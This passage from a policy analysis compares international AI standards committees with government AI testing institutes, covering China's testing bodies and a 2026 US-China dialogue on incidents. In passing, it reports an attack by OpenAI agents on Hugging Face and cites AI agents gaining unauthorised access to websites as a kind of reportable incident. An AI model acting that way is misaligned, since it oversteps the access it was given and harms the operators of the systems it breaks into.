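Fort hopes that institutes can represent the public interest in SC 42 and make national delegations less dependent on companies for technical advice. Interviews by Roberts and Ziosi support the case for this. One interviewee said that large technology companies have well-paid people who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

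An institute could lend one or two experienced testers to a delegation, but it might want them back whenever a new model arrived. The testers would also need a majority of their national committee to agree with them. Unlike the Commission officials who observe JTC 21, they would have no say in whether the finished standard gained legal force, so other delegates could ignore them more easily.

Another concern is that the institutes depend on developers for access, so an institute employee might hesitate to fight for a rule that a cooperative developer strongly opposed. A delegation could reduce this risk by also including academics and consumer groups with enough funding to attend regularly. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries.

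The institutes' government testers might do more to fill a gap in standards bodies' knowledge of the newest AI models. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards work. Some of those companies' engineers know the newest models very well, and the testers are among the few outsiders with comparable experience.

### China's testers and committees

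China had no official national safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues published their review in 2025. Drawing on earlier IAPS research, they listed five organisations that together did similar work. Fort describes some of them in more detail, as do Adan and colleagues.

- The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, evaluates AI models on its Fangsheng platform.
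- The Shanghai AI Lab, which has government backing, developed the evaluation platform OpenCompass and a benchmark that includes help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a research organisation that Fort considers similar to a safety institute in some ways.
- The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University studies policy and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.
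- TC260 is the national standards committee for cyber security.

TC260's place on the list shows that China does not separate the two kinds of work the way Britain does. Fort noted in 2024 that China had already drafted a standard with specific tests that a generative AI model must pass before its developer can register it. China can therefore make a test a condition for offering a product without first taking the test through an international committee. This helps China act quickly, but it also gives foreign developers a reason to ask for international rules.

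China and the United States are both active in SC 42, so they already have a forum for negotiating technical standards. They cannot easily discuss secret tests there, because dozens of other delegations would see the drafts. A bilateral dialogue could cover some of those tests.

The US and Chinese governments announced such a dialogue in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet for it by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions testing or standards.

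On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the US and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quoted him directly. Exchanging practices falls short of agreeing on a common test, and Bessent's quoted remarks did not mention technical standards. The dialogue may help each side understand how the other tests its models, but there is little sign so far that it will produce a standard.

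The incident channel comes closer to Fort's proposal, since she named incident response as a good subject for the two countries. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that the channel's technical staff could work through existing safety institutes or new regulators.

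Experts have different incidents in mind. Triolo expected notifications when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution emphasised serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might be used often under Triolo's definition, but only once a problem had become severe under Chan's. Two governments could agree on a definition without waiting for SC 42, which has its own project on incident reporting, and the committee could later learn from how that definition worked in practice.

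Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. If so, admitting selected Chinese research bodies to the Network as observers, as IAPS suggests, may be easier than negotiating a full set of standards. Members could, for example, invite the Shanghai AI Lab to a project on multilingual testing without sharing details of tests for biological weapons.

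### The case for waiting for consensus

Test methods contain choices that testers may not recognise as political. A government that built the four-fifths rule into a test of recruitment software would export an American legal idea along with the test. In a consensus committee, a British delegate could point out the conflict with British law before companies had paid to redesign their products. Fewer people could notice the conflict if one institute, or even ten, wrote the test.

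A mistake in an early standard can last a long time. Companies design products around a test, auditors learn to use it, and regulators start asking for it. Each then has a reason to oppose a change, even if researchers have shown that the test measures the wrong thing. Waiting to set a standard gives researchers time to find out which methods work and gives the people who will have to follow the rules a chance to object while change is still easy.

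Consensus also helps a standard survive political disputes. If China, the United States and Brazil have all accepted a text, none of them can easily dismiss it later as another country's trade policy.

Waiting for a standards committee to reach consensus leaves many decisions to developers, who continue to release models and choose their own tests in the meantime. The EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards for them were late. A country's right to vote on a future standard does little for people harmed by untested systems before that standard exists. Consensus may also involve fewer countries than the membership list suggests. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that delegates from poorer countries often abstain because they cannot follow the work closely enough.

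Supporters of consensus could accept temporary rules in urgent cases and still insist that lasting rules need wider agreement. Their position is strongest where a test determines which products people may sell.

### The case for government testing first

A committee cannot sensibly choose among test methods that nobody has tried. The Network discovered how much its graders disagreed only by running tests. Delegates debating the wording of a grading rule could have missed the problem for months. Government testers can also find a dangerous weakness in time for a developer to fix it.

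Delays in setting standards could cause harm. If a committee had started work on a standard for containing AI agents in the week that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, at ISO's average pace the standard would be ready in the summer of 2029. An institute can try a method immediately and correct it after the next test. Its findings are usually not binding, so a mistake should do less harm than a faulty legal requirement.

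Early testing can also lead to better standards. Singapore's proposal for SC 42 cites the Network's joint exercises. Without them, the drafters would have had to rely more on companies' experience.

Tests that institutes introduce as temporary tend to become permanent. Other evaluators copy the software, companies prepare for the same tasks, and a standards committee may later hesitate to overturn a widely used method. Even non-binding findings can influence a minister's decision. Governments also choose what to test according to their own interests. The British and American institutes both focus mostly on security, so a long period of government testing could produce excellent measures of hacking but few of discrimination.

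An expiry date would address part of this objection. A government could publish a test for immediate use and commit to withdrawing it after, say, two years unless a standards body had adopted it or outsiders had been able to challenge it in a new consultation. The institute could still replace the test's tasks in the meantime. However, the government might be reluctant to keep its promise if the test had become useful in negotiations with other countries.
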